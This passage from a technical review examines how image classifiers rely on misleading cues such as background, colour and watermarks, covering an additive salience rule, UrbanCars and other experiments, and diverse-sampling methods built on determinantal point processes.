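Such a solution spreads weight over every feature that helps. Suppose every training cat is white and every lion is tan, and let the causal feature have magnitude $a$ and colour have magnitude $b$. Each cat is then the point $(a, b)$ and each lion is $(-a, -b)$, so the best weights are proportional to $(a, b)$. The causal feature contributes $a^2$ to the score of a white cat, and colour contributes $b^2$. A tan cat scores $a^2 - b^2$, which is negative if $b > a$, so the classifier then labels it a lion.

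A few tan cats in the training data can eliminate this effect. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider a dataset with four distinct points, one for each combination of class and misleading cue. The maximum-margin classifier ignores the cue, however rare the exceptions to the usual pairing of cue and class are, because any weight on the cue would bring the boundary closer to them. They then give two reasons why classifiers trained on real data still use the cue.

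One is that real cats do not all sit at a single point. The more examples there are, the larger the weights a classifier needs to separate them by causal features alone. It can be cheaper to use colour for the typical animals and causal features for the few exceptions. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. If the cue takes the values $\pm 1$, its weight $w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ satisfies

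$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\mathrm{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

For $r = 0.01$, the weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the cue then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify an example that had a margin of 1.

The other reason a classifier relies on the background cue is that training stops before its early reliance on the cue is fully corrected. At the start, the weight on a cue that agrees with the label with probability $p$ grows at a rate proportional to $2p - 1$. The later correction is extremely slow, because the cue's share of the score shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time. To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues duplicated the examples in which the cue agrees with the label until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. The networks became more dependent on the cue, even though duplicating examples doesn't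 change the maximum-margin solution.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition under which a linear model favours a misleading feature over a causal one: $\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$. Here $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the misleading and causal features, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the misleading feature predicts the correct label. When $\alpha$ is 95%, the model favours the misleading feature if it is more than 1.11 times as strong as the causal one.

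A classifier can also rely on a misleading cue and memorise the training examples that contradict it. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. Each example had a causal feature that always predicted the label, a misleading feature that was ten times as large and right 90% of the time, and 298 features of pure noise. The model classified all the training examples correctly, but its accuracy fell below 40% on data where the misleading feature was right only 10% of the time. It had used the misleading feature for most training examples and fitted the noise in the rest. In the cats and lions example, this would mean learning the tan cats by incidental details of their photographs.

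Puli and colleagues proposed loss functions that push all margins towards the same value, and proved that a classifier with exactly equal margins in this task uses only the causal feature. But margins are not the whole explanation. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that even when training controls the margin, a linear network can favour the feature shared by most examples, because examples vary within each group. In one of their datasets, 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs are dark, which gives the classifier an object-side cue like the one in the cats and lions example.

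### Alavi's additive rule

To predict what happens when someone removes the background cue, we need to know how the remaining cues combine. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works this out for a linear classifier with one causal feature and $k$ misleading ones:

$$x_c = a\,Y Z_c, \qquad x_j = b_j\,Y Z_j \quad \text{for each misleading cue } j$$

The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each $Z$ is $+1$ if its cue points to the correct class and $-1$ if it points to the wrong one. The causal feature has magnitude $a$ and points to the correct class with probability $p$. Misleading cue $j$ has magnitude $b_j$ and points to the correct class with probability $\rho_j$.

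Alavi defines the salience $s$ of a cue, its influence on the decision, in two settings. One is logistic regression with unlimited data and imperfect cues, where salience is the log-odds of the cue's reliability. The other is the maximum-margin solution on noiseless data, where it is the squared magnitude:

$$\text{logistic: } s_c = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},\quad s_j = \ln\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j} \qquad\qquad \text{maximum margin: } s_c = a^2,\quad s_j = b_j^2$$

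If the cues are independent given the label, then by Bayes' rule each adds its own log-odds to the evidence for a class, and logistic regression can represent this sum exactly. Increasing a cue's magnitude makes no difference in this setting, because a smaller weight cancels the increase.

To remove a cue, Alavi replaces it with a random value in every training example and keeps the label. The cue is then right half the time, so its log-odds are zero and the classifier gives it no weight. Let $U$ be the set of misleading cues that remain. All examples in a group have the same values of $Z_j$, so if the causal feature is right, they share the margin

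$$M = s_c + \sum_{j \in U} Z_j\, s_j$$

and the classifier is correct exactly when $M > 0$. In other words, add the saliences of the cues that point to the correct class and subtract those of the cues that point to the wrong one. The same rule holds in both settings.

The rule depends on three main conditions: the cues must be independent of one another given the label, the predictor must be linear, and any removed cue must be fully randomised. The cat and lion example meets the independence condition in the idealised case, where tan cats are equally rare on both backgrounds.

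Linearity is the most restrictive condition. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were relatively unbiased towards the more available feature, and that adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units created the bias. Alavi's two settings also treat reliability and magnitude separately, so neither describes a network that weighs one against the other. The features in the model are given, whereas a deep network has to learn them. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) found that misleading cues affect the whole network, with early layers mainly encoding the misleading features and later layers mainly losing the causal ones.

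### Removing the background from the cats and lions

Suppose the causal feature is right 90% of the time, because the network sometimes misreads the mane or the face, and that background and colour are each right 95% of the time. The model is symmetric, so here 5% of lions are white. The saliences are 2.20 for the causal feature and 2.94 for each of the other two. The table gives the margins of the four groups of cats when the causal feature is right, and their accuracy when it is allowed to fail 10% of the time:

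| Group | Share of cats | Margin before | Accuracy before | Margin after removing background | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, indoors | 90.25% | +8.09 | 100% | +5.14 | 100% |
| White, grassland | 4.75% | +2.20 | 90% | +5.14 | 100% |
| Tan, indoors | 4.75% | +2.20 | 90% | −0.75 | 0% |
| Tan, grassland | 0.25% | −3.69 | 0% | −0.75 | 0% |

Before the background cue is removed, any two cues outweigh the third, so the classifier in effect takes a majority vote. A tan cat indoors is usually classified correctly because the background cancels the misleading colour, leaving the causal feature to determine the prediction. Without the background, colour outweighs the causal feature, and the classifier labels every tan animal a lion. Its average accuracy on data like the training set falls from 98.8% to 95%, because colour matches the correct label 95% of the time.

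If it worked perfectly, class-conditional alignment with the background as the domain would have the same effect on this linear classifier, because it would have to give the background zero weight. The classifier would now fail on tan cats indoors as well as on grassland.

Alavi proves that this kind of damage occurs exactly when the removed cue pointed to the correct class and its salience was at least as large as the group's positive margin. Here the background's salience (2.94) exceeded the margin (2.20). This offers an explanation for the Whac-a-Mole effect, in which suppressing one misleading cue seems to increase reliance on another. In the logistic setting, the weight on colour does not change, but colour decides more cases because the background no longer offsets it.

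The worst case, by contrast, never gets worse. The smallest margin belongs to the group in which every remaining cue misleads:

$$M_{\min} = s_c - \sum_{j \in U} s_j$$

Removing a cue takes a positive term out of the sum, which raises this minimum from −3.69 to −0.75 in the example. Worst-group accuracy therefore cannot fall, but it stays at zero here because the minimum is still negative.

The classifier gets every group right once the causal feature outweighs all the remaining misleading cues combined. A causal feature that is right 99% of the time has a salience of 4.60. At that salience, tan cats on grassland have a margin of −1.29 with the background cue and +1.65 without it, so removing the background alone is enough to classify them correctly.

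If colour is the only misleading cue left, the causal feature must be more reliable than colour to outweigh it, which here means above 95%. If both cues remained, it would have to be more than 99.7% reliable. These thresholds assume equal numbers of cats and lions. If only one animal in ten were a cat, every cat's margin would fall by a further 2.20, and the classifier would again misclassify tan cats, even with the 99% feature.

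Removing the most salient cue first requires the fewest removals, but domain labels may identify a different cue. Suppose the background is right only 80% of the time, with a salience of 1.39, and the causal feature and colour are right 90% and 95% of the time, as before. Removing the background leaves tan cats with a margin of −0.75. Removing colour instead would give every group a margin of at least +0.81, but labels that record only the background provide no basis for choosing colour.

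### How closely the simulations matched

Alavi drew random data from the model, fitted logistic regressions, and compared their decisions with the rule's. With 100,000 training examples, the rule was wrong in 0.39% of 7,680 group evaluations. All of these errors were in near ties, where the margin was below 0.10. With 1,000 examples, the rule was wrong in 3.8% because the estimated weights were less precise.

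Another set of simulations tested the effect of removing a cue. Across 19,200 combinations of removed cues and groups, the rule correctly predicted whether accuracy would rise, fall or stay the same in 99.4% of cases. It predicted 813 declines, of which 98.4% occurred. In a maximum-margin simulation with misleading cues of magnitude 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and a causal feature of magnitude 1, removing the strongest misleading cue lowered the margin of the group misled by the other two from +0.68 to −0.13, so that group was then misclassified, as predicted.

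These simulations satisfy the model's assumptions by construction, so they confirm the algebra and show how much data is needed for it to hold. They don't show whether the rule describes deep networks, which Alavi tested on images.

The rule's predictions matched the results much less well when Alavi randomised the cue in only half of the training examples. Of the predicted declines, 35% occurred, and the rule was wrong about 12% of groups even with 100,000 examples. The cue is still informative in this case, since a background that is right 95% of the time behaves roughly like one that is right 72.5% of the time, with a salience of 0.97. In the worked example, tan cats indoors would then have a margin of about +0.22 and remain correct, while tan cats on grassland would have a margin of about −1.72.

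Domain generalisation methods that only penalise the use of the background may likewise leave a classifier partly reliant on it. Compared with removing the background cue completely, a weak penalty could let the classifier still recognise tan cats indoors but leave it further from classifying the worst group correctly.

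## Experiments that remove one cue and measure reliance on another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment on deep networks that closely resembles the example of a background cue and a colour cue, each right 95% of the time. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, they built a dataset called UrbanCars with two misleading cues of exactly this strength. They trained networks to ignore one cue and measured how much the other then hurt performance.

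### UrbanCars

The task is to classify a car's body type as "urban", such as a sedan or hatchback, or "country", such as a truck or van. The researchers cut cars out of photographs and pasted each one onto a background, with a smaller second object to its right. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and country backgrounds include forest and field roads. Urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs, and country objects include cows and horses.

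The training set has 4,000 pictures of each class of car. Within each class, 95% of the pictures have the kind of background that matches the class and, independently, 95% have the matching kind of second object. Both cues therefore match the class in 90.25% of the training pictures, only one does in 9.5%, and neither does in 0.25%. The two classes, two kinds of background and two kinds of second object make eight groups. In the test set, neither cue predicts the class.

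Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects the groups where both cues mislead, so Li and colleagues added three measures. Each is the accuracy on one kind of picture minus the average accuracy, where the average weights each group by its share of the training data. The background gap uses pictures where only the background misleads, the object gap uses pictures where only the second object misleads, and the combined gap uses pictures where both do.

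Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) is the method that Sagawa and colleagues used on blond hair and waterbirds. During training it gives extra weight to whichever group has the highest loss. If only the backgrounds have labels, it works with four groups, one for each combination of class and background, and has no information about the hydrants and cows. The results, in percent and percentage points, were:

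| Labels available | Training | Average accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Ordinary | 97.8 | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 |
| Background | Group DRO | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Second object | Ordinary | 97.6 | −15.4 | −11.0 | −68.8 |
| Second object | Group DRO | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Both | Ordinary | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
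| Both | Group DRO | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

The three rows for ordinary training differ slightly because the researchers also used the available labels to decide when to stop training.

When group DRO used only background labels, it shrank the background gap by about ten points but more than doubled the object gap. When it used only object labels, the object gap almost disappeared but the background gap doubled. The combined gap narrowed in both cases. Using labels for both cues narrowed all three gaps but lowered average accuracy by six points. With only background labels, average accuracy fell by less than two points, so someone who watched only that number would hardly have noticed the wider object gap.

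Li and colleagues tested three other methods that use cue labels. The first retrains only the network's last layer on a balanced selection of the training pictures, and the second trains the whole network on such a selection. The third, domain-independent training, gives each background its own output layer on top of shared features. The next table shows accuracies instead of gaps, for networks trained with background labels only. The figures for "both cues right" are calculated from the published averages and the group shares.

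| Training | Both cues right | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4 | 83.2 | 86.5 | 29.3 |
| Last layer retrained | 98.8 | 87.6 | 83.8 | 38.5 |
| Group DRO | 97.8 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Balanced selection | 94.5 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Domain-independent | 96.1 | 96.9 | 67.7 | 69.5 |

In the last two columns, the object is misleading and only the background differs. Under the additive rule, the two groups have the same margin once the background has no weight, so the columns should be equal. They are nearly equal for the balanced selection and for domain-independent training, but they still differ by about 30 points under group DRO, so that network still used the background.

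The rule's other predictions also hold. In all eight experiments with labels for one cue (four methods, two choices of cue), the gap for the unlabelled cue widened, and accuracy when both cues were misleading rose by 2 to 40 points.

Li and colleagues describe the wider gap as increased reliance on the other cue, but the gap can widen without any increase in reliance. When the background was right, a misleading object lowered accuracy by 13 points under ordinary training and 29 under group DRO. When the background was also misleading, the drops were 54 and 52 points. Averaged over the two kinds of background, the drop was 33 points for ordinary training, 40 for group DRO, 38 for the balanced selection and 28 for domain-independent training. Some of the methods may therefore have made the network rely more on the object, but much of the wider gap comes from losing a background cue that used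 to outweigh the misleading object.

The gap sizes also depend on the training settings. When Alavi repeated the experiment, ordinary training gave an object gap of −10.1, close to the original, but a background gap of −8.3 and a combined gap of −61.4.

### How closely the second object resembles body colour

In UrbanCars, the researchers control both cues, so they can trace differences between the groups to the cues rather than to some other property of the pictures. The results show that a network trained against a labelled cue can still fail because of an unlabelled one. But the researchers chose how strong the cues were, so the results don't show how common such pairs of cues are in real data.

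A fire hydrant only partly matches the object-side feature of Leng and colleagues, because it is a separate object in the scene and not a property of the car. One could crop it out or paint over it without altering the car, whereas a cat's coat occupies the same pixels as the features that identify the cat. A hydrant is also harder for a network to recognise than a coat's colour.

The other test is whether a feature varies with the domain labels within a class, and by that test the hydrant does belong with coat colour. If the background is the domain, 95% of urban cars in each domain have an urban object, so the second object satisfies class-conditional invariance exactly.

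Invariant prediction, however, would reject the co-occurring object as a cue, because 95% of cars on urban backgrounds are urban, compared with 5% on country backgrounds. A car beside a hydrant is therefore an urban car with probability 0.997 on an urban background and 0.5 on a country one. This makes UrbanCars an easier case for IRM than the cats and lions example with equal class proportions.

The published results do not directly test Leng and colleagues' argument. Li and colleagues used background labels only with methods that reweight or rebalance the data or give each background its own output layer, not with methods that align feature distributions. Alavi ran IRM on UrbanCars, but with labels for both cues, which defined four training domains. Worst-group accuracy rose from 20.0% to 66.7%, compared with 80.5% for group DRO with the same labels. A direct test would require training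 IRM and the alignment methods with background labels alone.

### The colour of buses and trucks

*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* reports an experiment on color, a property of the classified object itself. Buses and trucks in street scenes are often white. The researchers cropped pictures of them and removed those with many other objects. To vary how strongly white was associated with trucks, they made four versions of the data, in which the share of white trucks was 75%, 80%, 85% and 90%.

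The paper sets the share of non-white buses at one minus the share of white trucks. Taken literally, this would make white equally common in both classes, so colour would not help tell them apart. The researchers presumably meant the share of white buses, which would make 90% of trucks and 10% of buses white in the most biased version.

They trained a detector on each version and tested it both on data with the same bias and on the original test data. As the share of white trucks rose from 75% to 90%, accuracy on trucks in the biased tests rose by 4.2%, but average precision for trucks on the original test data fell by 21%.

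This agrees with the additive rule. In the rule's logistic setting, a cue that is right 75% of the time has a salience of 1.10 and one that is right 90% of the time has a salience of 2.20, so the influence of colour should double over this range. The paper also shows a white bus, about the size of a truck, that every detector in the comparison except the paper's own labelled as a truck. This is only one picture, but it shows the mistake we would expect from the colour rule.

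The experiment complements UrbanCars because it tests a relevant cue, the object's own colour, but it has no second cue to remove. Cropping removed much of the surroundings in every version of the data, so the experiment does not compare a detector that could use the background with one that could not. The results show that a detector relies more on an object's colour as the correlation in training grows, but not whether suppressing the background would make that reliance more harmful.

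### Cats and dogs with four added cues

To see whether the additive rule describes deep networks, Alavi added four cues to small photographs of cats and dogs: a white or black patch in one corner, a slight red or blue tint, a green or magenta border, and faint horizontal or vertical stripes. Each cue agreed with the label 95% of the time. Alavi trained ResNet-18s, which are standard 18-layer image classifiers, from scratch on 4,000 pictures per class.

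Alavi removed every possible combination of the cues by randomising them in the training pictures, and did five training runs for each of the 16 combinations. The cues were computer-generated, so each test picture could appear with all 16 combinations of correct and misleading cues.

Ordinary training gave 99.2% accuracy on data like the training set and 0% on the worst group. Average worst-group accuracy depended on the number of cues removed as follows:

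| Cues removed | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 70.9% |

Removing three of four misleading cues can leave a network hardly more robust than before. When only the corner patch remained, the networks scored 95.0% on data like the training set and averaged 50.0% over the 16 groups. A program that looked only at the patch would get the same scores. When Alavi replaced the animal with one from the other class and left the cues unchanged, the networks never predicted the new animal's class.

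The rule explains this result. A network that could use only the animals recognised about 73% of them, which corresponds to a salience of about 1.0. A single 95% cue has a salience of 2.94, so one such cue is enough to outweigh the animal. The best partial result, 22.1%, came from removing every cue except the tint, which was one of the two cues with the least influence on ordinary networks.

Alavi also compared each group's accuracy before and after removing each further cue. Of the 512 comparisons, 72.5% showed a statistically significant change, and the rule correctly predicted the direction of 97.6% of those changes. Accuracy dropped by 32.7 points on average where the removed cue had pointed to the right class and a misleading cue remained. The worst group's margin improved in all 32 removal steps.

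Groups with no misleading cues left still lost 8.5 points on average when a helpful cue was removed, and 24.5 points when that cue was the last one. This contradicts the prediction that the animal alone would be enough. The prediction assumes that the network recognizes the animal correctly, but this network often did not, and the helpful cues had been compensating for its errors.

The networks were also sensitive to how strong the cues looked. At the strengths Alavi first planned, the ranking of the cues varied between training runs, so Alavi weakened the tint and the stripes until the ranking was consistent. The experiment therefore tests the rule when all four cues compete, whereas a network trained on natural pictures may ignore some of its available cues.

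A larger version had eight cues, and Alavi removed four of them. In the 15 groups where the only misleading cues were among the other four, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Accuracy fell significantly in 11 of these groups and improved in none, so training against one set of cues gave no protection against the other.

The eight-cue experiment also showed that counting changed predictions can understate a network's reliance on a cue. Randomising one cue in the test pictures changed at most 1.3% of an ordinary network's predictions, because the other seven outweighed it. An auditor who tested each cue this way could conclude that the network used none of them. Measuring changes in the network's score for each class revealed its reliance on all eight, since the scores can change even when the prediction does not.

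### Birds with a background and a watermark

Alavi's second image experiment used real photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes. The background agreed with the class 95% of the time. A semi-transparent stock-photo watermark was the second cue, and it agreed 90% of the time. The networks had already learned general visual features from ImageNet. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Cue removed | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Worst group |
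|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | – | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Watermark | 86.2 | – | 85.8 |
| Both | – | – | 98.2 |

The side effects have the predicted sign but are small, at 3.8 and 5.7 points. Removing the background alone raised worst-group accuracy by almost 27 points. The contrast with the cats and dogs results fits the additive rule, since these networks detect the causal feature much more reliably.

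Alavi repeated the experiment with six networks. Larger networks with more pretraining did better, but all six still relied on the cues. After ordinary training, worst-group accuracy ranged from 54.7% for the smallest network to 85.4% for the largest. Removing both cues raised it to between 97.1% and 99.4% for all six.

Watermarks and hydrants are not properties of the birds and cars being classified. None of these experiments removes a background cue while leaving a misleading property of the classified object in place, which is the situation Leng and colleagues describe.

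### Watermark, texture and background in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also studied cues that nobody had added deliberately. Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. The researchers added a similar watermark to every test picture to create ImageNet-W. The overall accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, dropped from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across all the models they tested, accuracy dropped by an average of 10.7 points.

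Texture is closer to coat colour, since it can belong to the object. The classic test uses pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. As *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) explains, the usual score is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ count the pictures that the model assigns to the class of the shape and of the texture. ResNet-50 follows the texture on 70–80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). A preference for texture persists in standard models: *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found it again, and found that training with guidance from language shifted models towards shape.

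The score is an imperfect measure of reliance on the object's own texture, because the process that makes the images also covers the background with the conflicting texture. *Visual Anagrams* reports that erasing the texture from the background raised the apparent preference for shape by as much as training on restyled images did. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* adds that the texture cue can also contain outlines. Both problems make it harder to distinguish reliance on the background from reliance on the object.

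ImageNet allows one comparison in which the background cue gets weaker and a texture cue remains. Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on pictures with objects pasted onto backgrounds from other classes. The accuracy lost to mismatched backgrounds shrank from 5.2 to 4.7 points. The losses on two texture tests also shrank slightly, from 69.4 to 68.4 points and from 56.2 to 54.5, so there was no sign of greater harm from texture. This is weak evidence against the pattern in UrbanCars, because the retraining barely changed the network's use of backgrounds.

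The watermark's boost to carton accuracy rose from 30 to 36 points, which appeared to follow the UrbanCars pattern. However, the ImageNet test set has only 50 carton images, so the increase amounts to three of them.

Researchers can find several cues at once without planting them. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) mapped which parts of the input classifiers relied on in five datasets, including faces, chest X-rays and skin lesions. Within a single dataset, they found several recurring patterns with different error rates. A map averaged over the whole dataset would have hidden these patterns.

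### Current vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in words. They learn from vast collections of images and text without domain labels, so outside researchers cannot easily remove one cue from training and measure how much the model relies on another. Most tests instead change the image and keep the model the same.

Alavi tested CLIP, an early model of this kind that matches pictures with captions, on the bird pictures with misleading backgrounds and watermarks, without further training. Its accuracy depended heavily on how the captions were worded. The larger of two versions had a worst-group accuracy of 83.5% when the captions described species, 74.3% with plain class names, and 34.5% when they mentioned habitat. Mentioning habitat makes the background relevant to the match, so only part of this drop is due to a fault in the model's vision.

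Reliance on neighbouring objects, like the hydrant, plausibly comes from the training data. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that CLIP is more accurate on combinations of things that often appear together in its training data. The same correlation appears in larger models that use CLIP as their vision encoder.

A model can make two different errors involving an object's own properties. If it is shown a purple lion and names another animal, it has used the colour to decide the class, as the cat classifier does. If it correctly names the lion but calls it tan, it has inferred the colour from the class.

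In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) tested vision–language models with ContraSense, a set of 4,698 questions about generated pictures that defy expectations. Some pictures show an object with an impossible property, such as a black banana, and others show one in an unlikely place or at an absurd size. The questions cover the object's category and colour, among other things, and each has five possible answers. The best closed model scored about 60%, compared with 96% for people. The model's score combines all question types, so it does not measure how often an odd colour led the model to name the wrong object.

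*CounterCount* (2026) altered the number of an object's parts in pictures, such as an animal's legs or a vehicle's wheels, and asked models to count them. The models did almost as well as people on the unaltered pictures and far worse on the altered ones. Their attention to the counted parts was too low, and redirecting attention there improved the answers. The models therefore had the information available but relied more on their expectations about the object.

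*When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) tested three small models with yes-or-no questions about whether an object had a given property. The paper concludes that expectations from language are not the main cause of false answers. They did matter for colour, where the strength of the expectation had a correlation of 0.42 with the rate of false "yes" answers across 49 colour words. For materials, the correlation was close to zero.

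*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) covers a wider range of cues. The researchers collected questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had answered wrongly, and kept those where a misleading correlation explained the error. They found 124 types of correlation and wrote 11 questions for each, ten of them with synthetic pictures. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% correctly. This result overstates the general problem because the researchers selected the types from one model's failures. It also predates the models of 2026.

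Further training on synthetic examples of some correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, and accuracy also improved on correlations not included in that training. In Alavi's eight-cue experiment, by contrast, training against four cues made the other four more harmful. The two studies differ in many ways, including model size and prior training, but the variety of misleading cues could explain the contrast. A network can do well in training against four fixed cues by relying on a fifth, but this works less often when the misleading cue changes from one example to the next.

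## Sampling diverse data to weaken both kinds of correlation

A rule such as "tan means lion" survives training because few examples contradict it. Leng and colleagues therefore proposed choosing the training data so that exceptions make up a larger share. Their method, DOMI, first selects diverse domains, then diverse batches of pictures from them. An existing method, such as MatchDG, DANN or Fish, then trains a model on the selection. Nobody has to record coat colour or any other property of the animals.

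DOMI is also meant to reduce computation. Some datasets have more than a hundred thousand domains, and Leng and colleagues argue that MatchDG and Fish become too slow because they compare every domain with every other. This is not quite right for Fish. Shi and colleagues point out that the sum of all the pairwise gradient products can be computed from the total gradient and the length of each domain's gradient, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of domains.

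### Six animals out of twelve

Leng and colleagues first tried the idea on the twelve cats and lions. They sampled three cats and three lions using four different methods, 30 times each, and measured how accurately the two misleading rules classified the sampled animals. Lower accuracy is better, because a model is less likely to learn a rule that fits its training data poorly.

| How the six animals were drawn | "Tan means lion" | "Grassland means lion" |
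|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Diverse in mane, face and colour | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Diverse in background | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Diverse in all four features | 0.78 | 0.49 |

Diverse sampling weakened only the correlations of the features it varied. Varying the backgrounds made background useless as a cue but left colour almost as accurate as before. The exact expected values for random draws are 0.83 and 0.67, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in the table are probably noise.

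The colour rule's accuracy fell less than the background rule's because every lion is tan. Even when a draw includes both tan cats, the colour rule classifies four of the six examples correctly, so its accuracy cannot go below 0.67.

The result also depends on diversifying within each class. All three lions are tan, so the most even colour mix across the six animals, three white and three tan, requires three white cats. The colour rule is then right every time, so diversifying across the whole selection would strengthen the correlation. Diversifying among the cats alone gives one or two tan cats, and the rule's average accuracy is about 0.75 if the two cases are equally common. The published 0.77 fits this second procedure.

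### What diverse domains can rule out

For real data, Leng and colleagues begin with their Proposition 1, which states that diverse domains help exclude spurious correlations. The argument starts from the set of all rules that do well on the first $k$ domains. The proper rule always remains in this set, but adding a very different domain eliminates many of the other rules, while adding a similar one eliminates few.

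In an experiment by Shi and colleagues, a network had to tell squares from ovals, and each training domain had its own pair of colours, one for each shape. In the test data, colour had no relation to shape. With ordinary training, test accuracy stayed close to chance for up to 20 domains and reached 95% only with 40 or more. Although colour is a property of the object here, more domains help because the colours change from one domain to the next.

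If tan cats are equally rare in every domain, adding more backgrounds does not remove the correlation between coat colour and label. More variety is not always better for domain-side features either. Lv, Liang and colleagues (2023) found in *Improving Generalization With Domain Convex Game* that generalisation does not always improve as the training domains become more diverse.

### Determinantal point processes

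DOMI draws its diverse sets with a determinantal point process (DPP), a probability distribution over subsets in which similar items rarely appear together (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012, *Determinantal Point Processes for Machine Learning*).

A DPP has a matrix $K$ with a row and a column for each item. The probability that the random set $Y$ contains every item in a group $A$ is

$$P(A \subseteq Y) = \det(K_A)$$

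where $K_A$ keeps only the rows and columns for the items in $A$. For two items this becomes

$$P(1, 2 \in Y) = K_{11}K_{22} - K_{12}^2.$$

The diagonal entries of $K$ are the probabilities of including each item, and $K_{12}$ reflects how similar the two items are. If each item has a probability of 0.5, independent draws would include both 25% of the time. A DPP with $K_{12} = 0.4$ includes both only 9% of the time.

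An ordinary DPP also makes the size of the set random. *k-DPPs* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2011) fixes the size at $k$, which suits a task like choosing five domains. The probability of a set $S$ of that size is proportional to $\det(L_S)$, where $L$ is a similarity matrix. If every item has similarity 1 with itself, a pair with similarity $s$ has determinant $1 - s^2$.

Suppose a DPP chooses two domains from living rooms, kitchens and grassland. Living rooms and kitchens have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.1 with grassland. The determinant is 0.19 for the two indoor domains and 0.99 for each of the other pairs, so the DPP picks the indoor pair about 9% of the time and each of the other pairs about 46% of the time. Uniform random choice would pick each pair a third of the time.

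The drawback is that exact sampling requires an eigendecomposition of the similarity matrix, and the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of items.

### The two levels of DOMI

At level one, DOMI trains an inverted DANN on a sample of the domains to learn features that predict the domain but not the class. It averages these features over the pictures in each domain, compares the averages to measure how similar the domains are, and uses a DPP to draw a diverse set of domains.

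At level two, DOMI cannot use the inverted DANN because the object-side cue has no labels. It instead trains an ordinary network with ERM on the selected domains and averages the network's features over each batch of pictures. It then compares the batches by these averages and selects a diverse set with a second DPP. The final classifier trains only on those batches.

Level two rests on the assumption that the ordinary network, trained with ERM, will learn shortcuts. Since level one has already made the domains diverse, Leng and colleagues expect the remaining shortcuts to be on the object side. The network's features would then capture coat colour, and batches that differ in those features would differ in colour.

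### Where the assumption can break

The background may still dominate the features, because level one selects whole domains and does not change the mix of animals within them. If the only domains are indoors and grassland, selecting both leaves most lions on grassland. An ordinary network can then keep using the background, and diverse batches would vary mainly in background. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* reports that, among photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, pairs with very similar features mostly shared a background, even when the birds looked quite different. This was true of both a network trained on those photographs and CLIP.

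The opposite problem arises if the network has learned the mane and the face, because the selected batches would then be diverse in the causal features and the colour imbalance would remain. Leng and colleagues used this effect to predict the result of another experiment, on pictures of clothes in which each rotation angle was a domain. In each of 20 rounds, they used the current model's features to choose diverse domains for training the next model. They expected accuracy to rise and fall between rounds, since a good model would select data that is diverse in the wrong features. The average variance of test accuracy was 82.2, compared with 31.3 for randomly chosen domains. This agrees with the prediction but does not show whether good and bad rounds alternated. If the explanation is right, a single pass through level two may also select the wrong kind of diversity.

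A third difficulty comes from selecting batches instead of individual pictures. In the experiment with rotated clothes, DOMI kept 115 of 157 batches, each with about 64 pictures. If 10% of cats are tan, a random batch of 64 cats and lions would contain about three tan cats. Even keeping the 115 batches with the most tan cats would raise their share among cats only to about 12% and lower the colour rule's training accuracy from 95% to about 94%. A DPP would achieve less, because it also favours batches with unusually few tan cats. The twelve-animal experiment avoided the problem by selecting individual animals whose features were already known.

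Shi and colleagues tested Fish on ten domains of squares and ovals. It scored 100% when each batch came from one domain, but only 50% when batches mixed domains at random. Randomly mixed batches are too similar for a comparison between them to reveal that colour is misleading.

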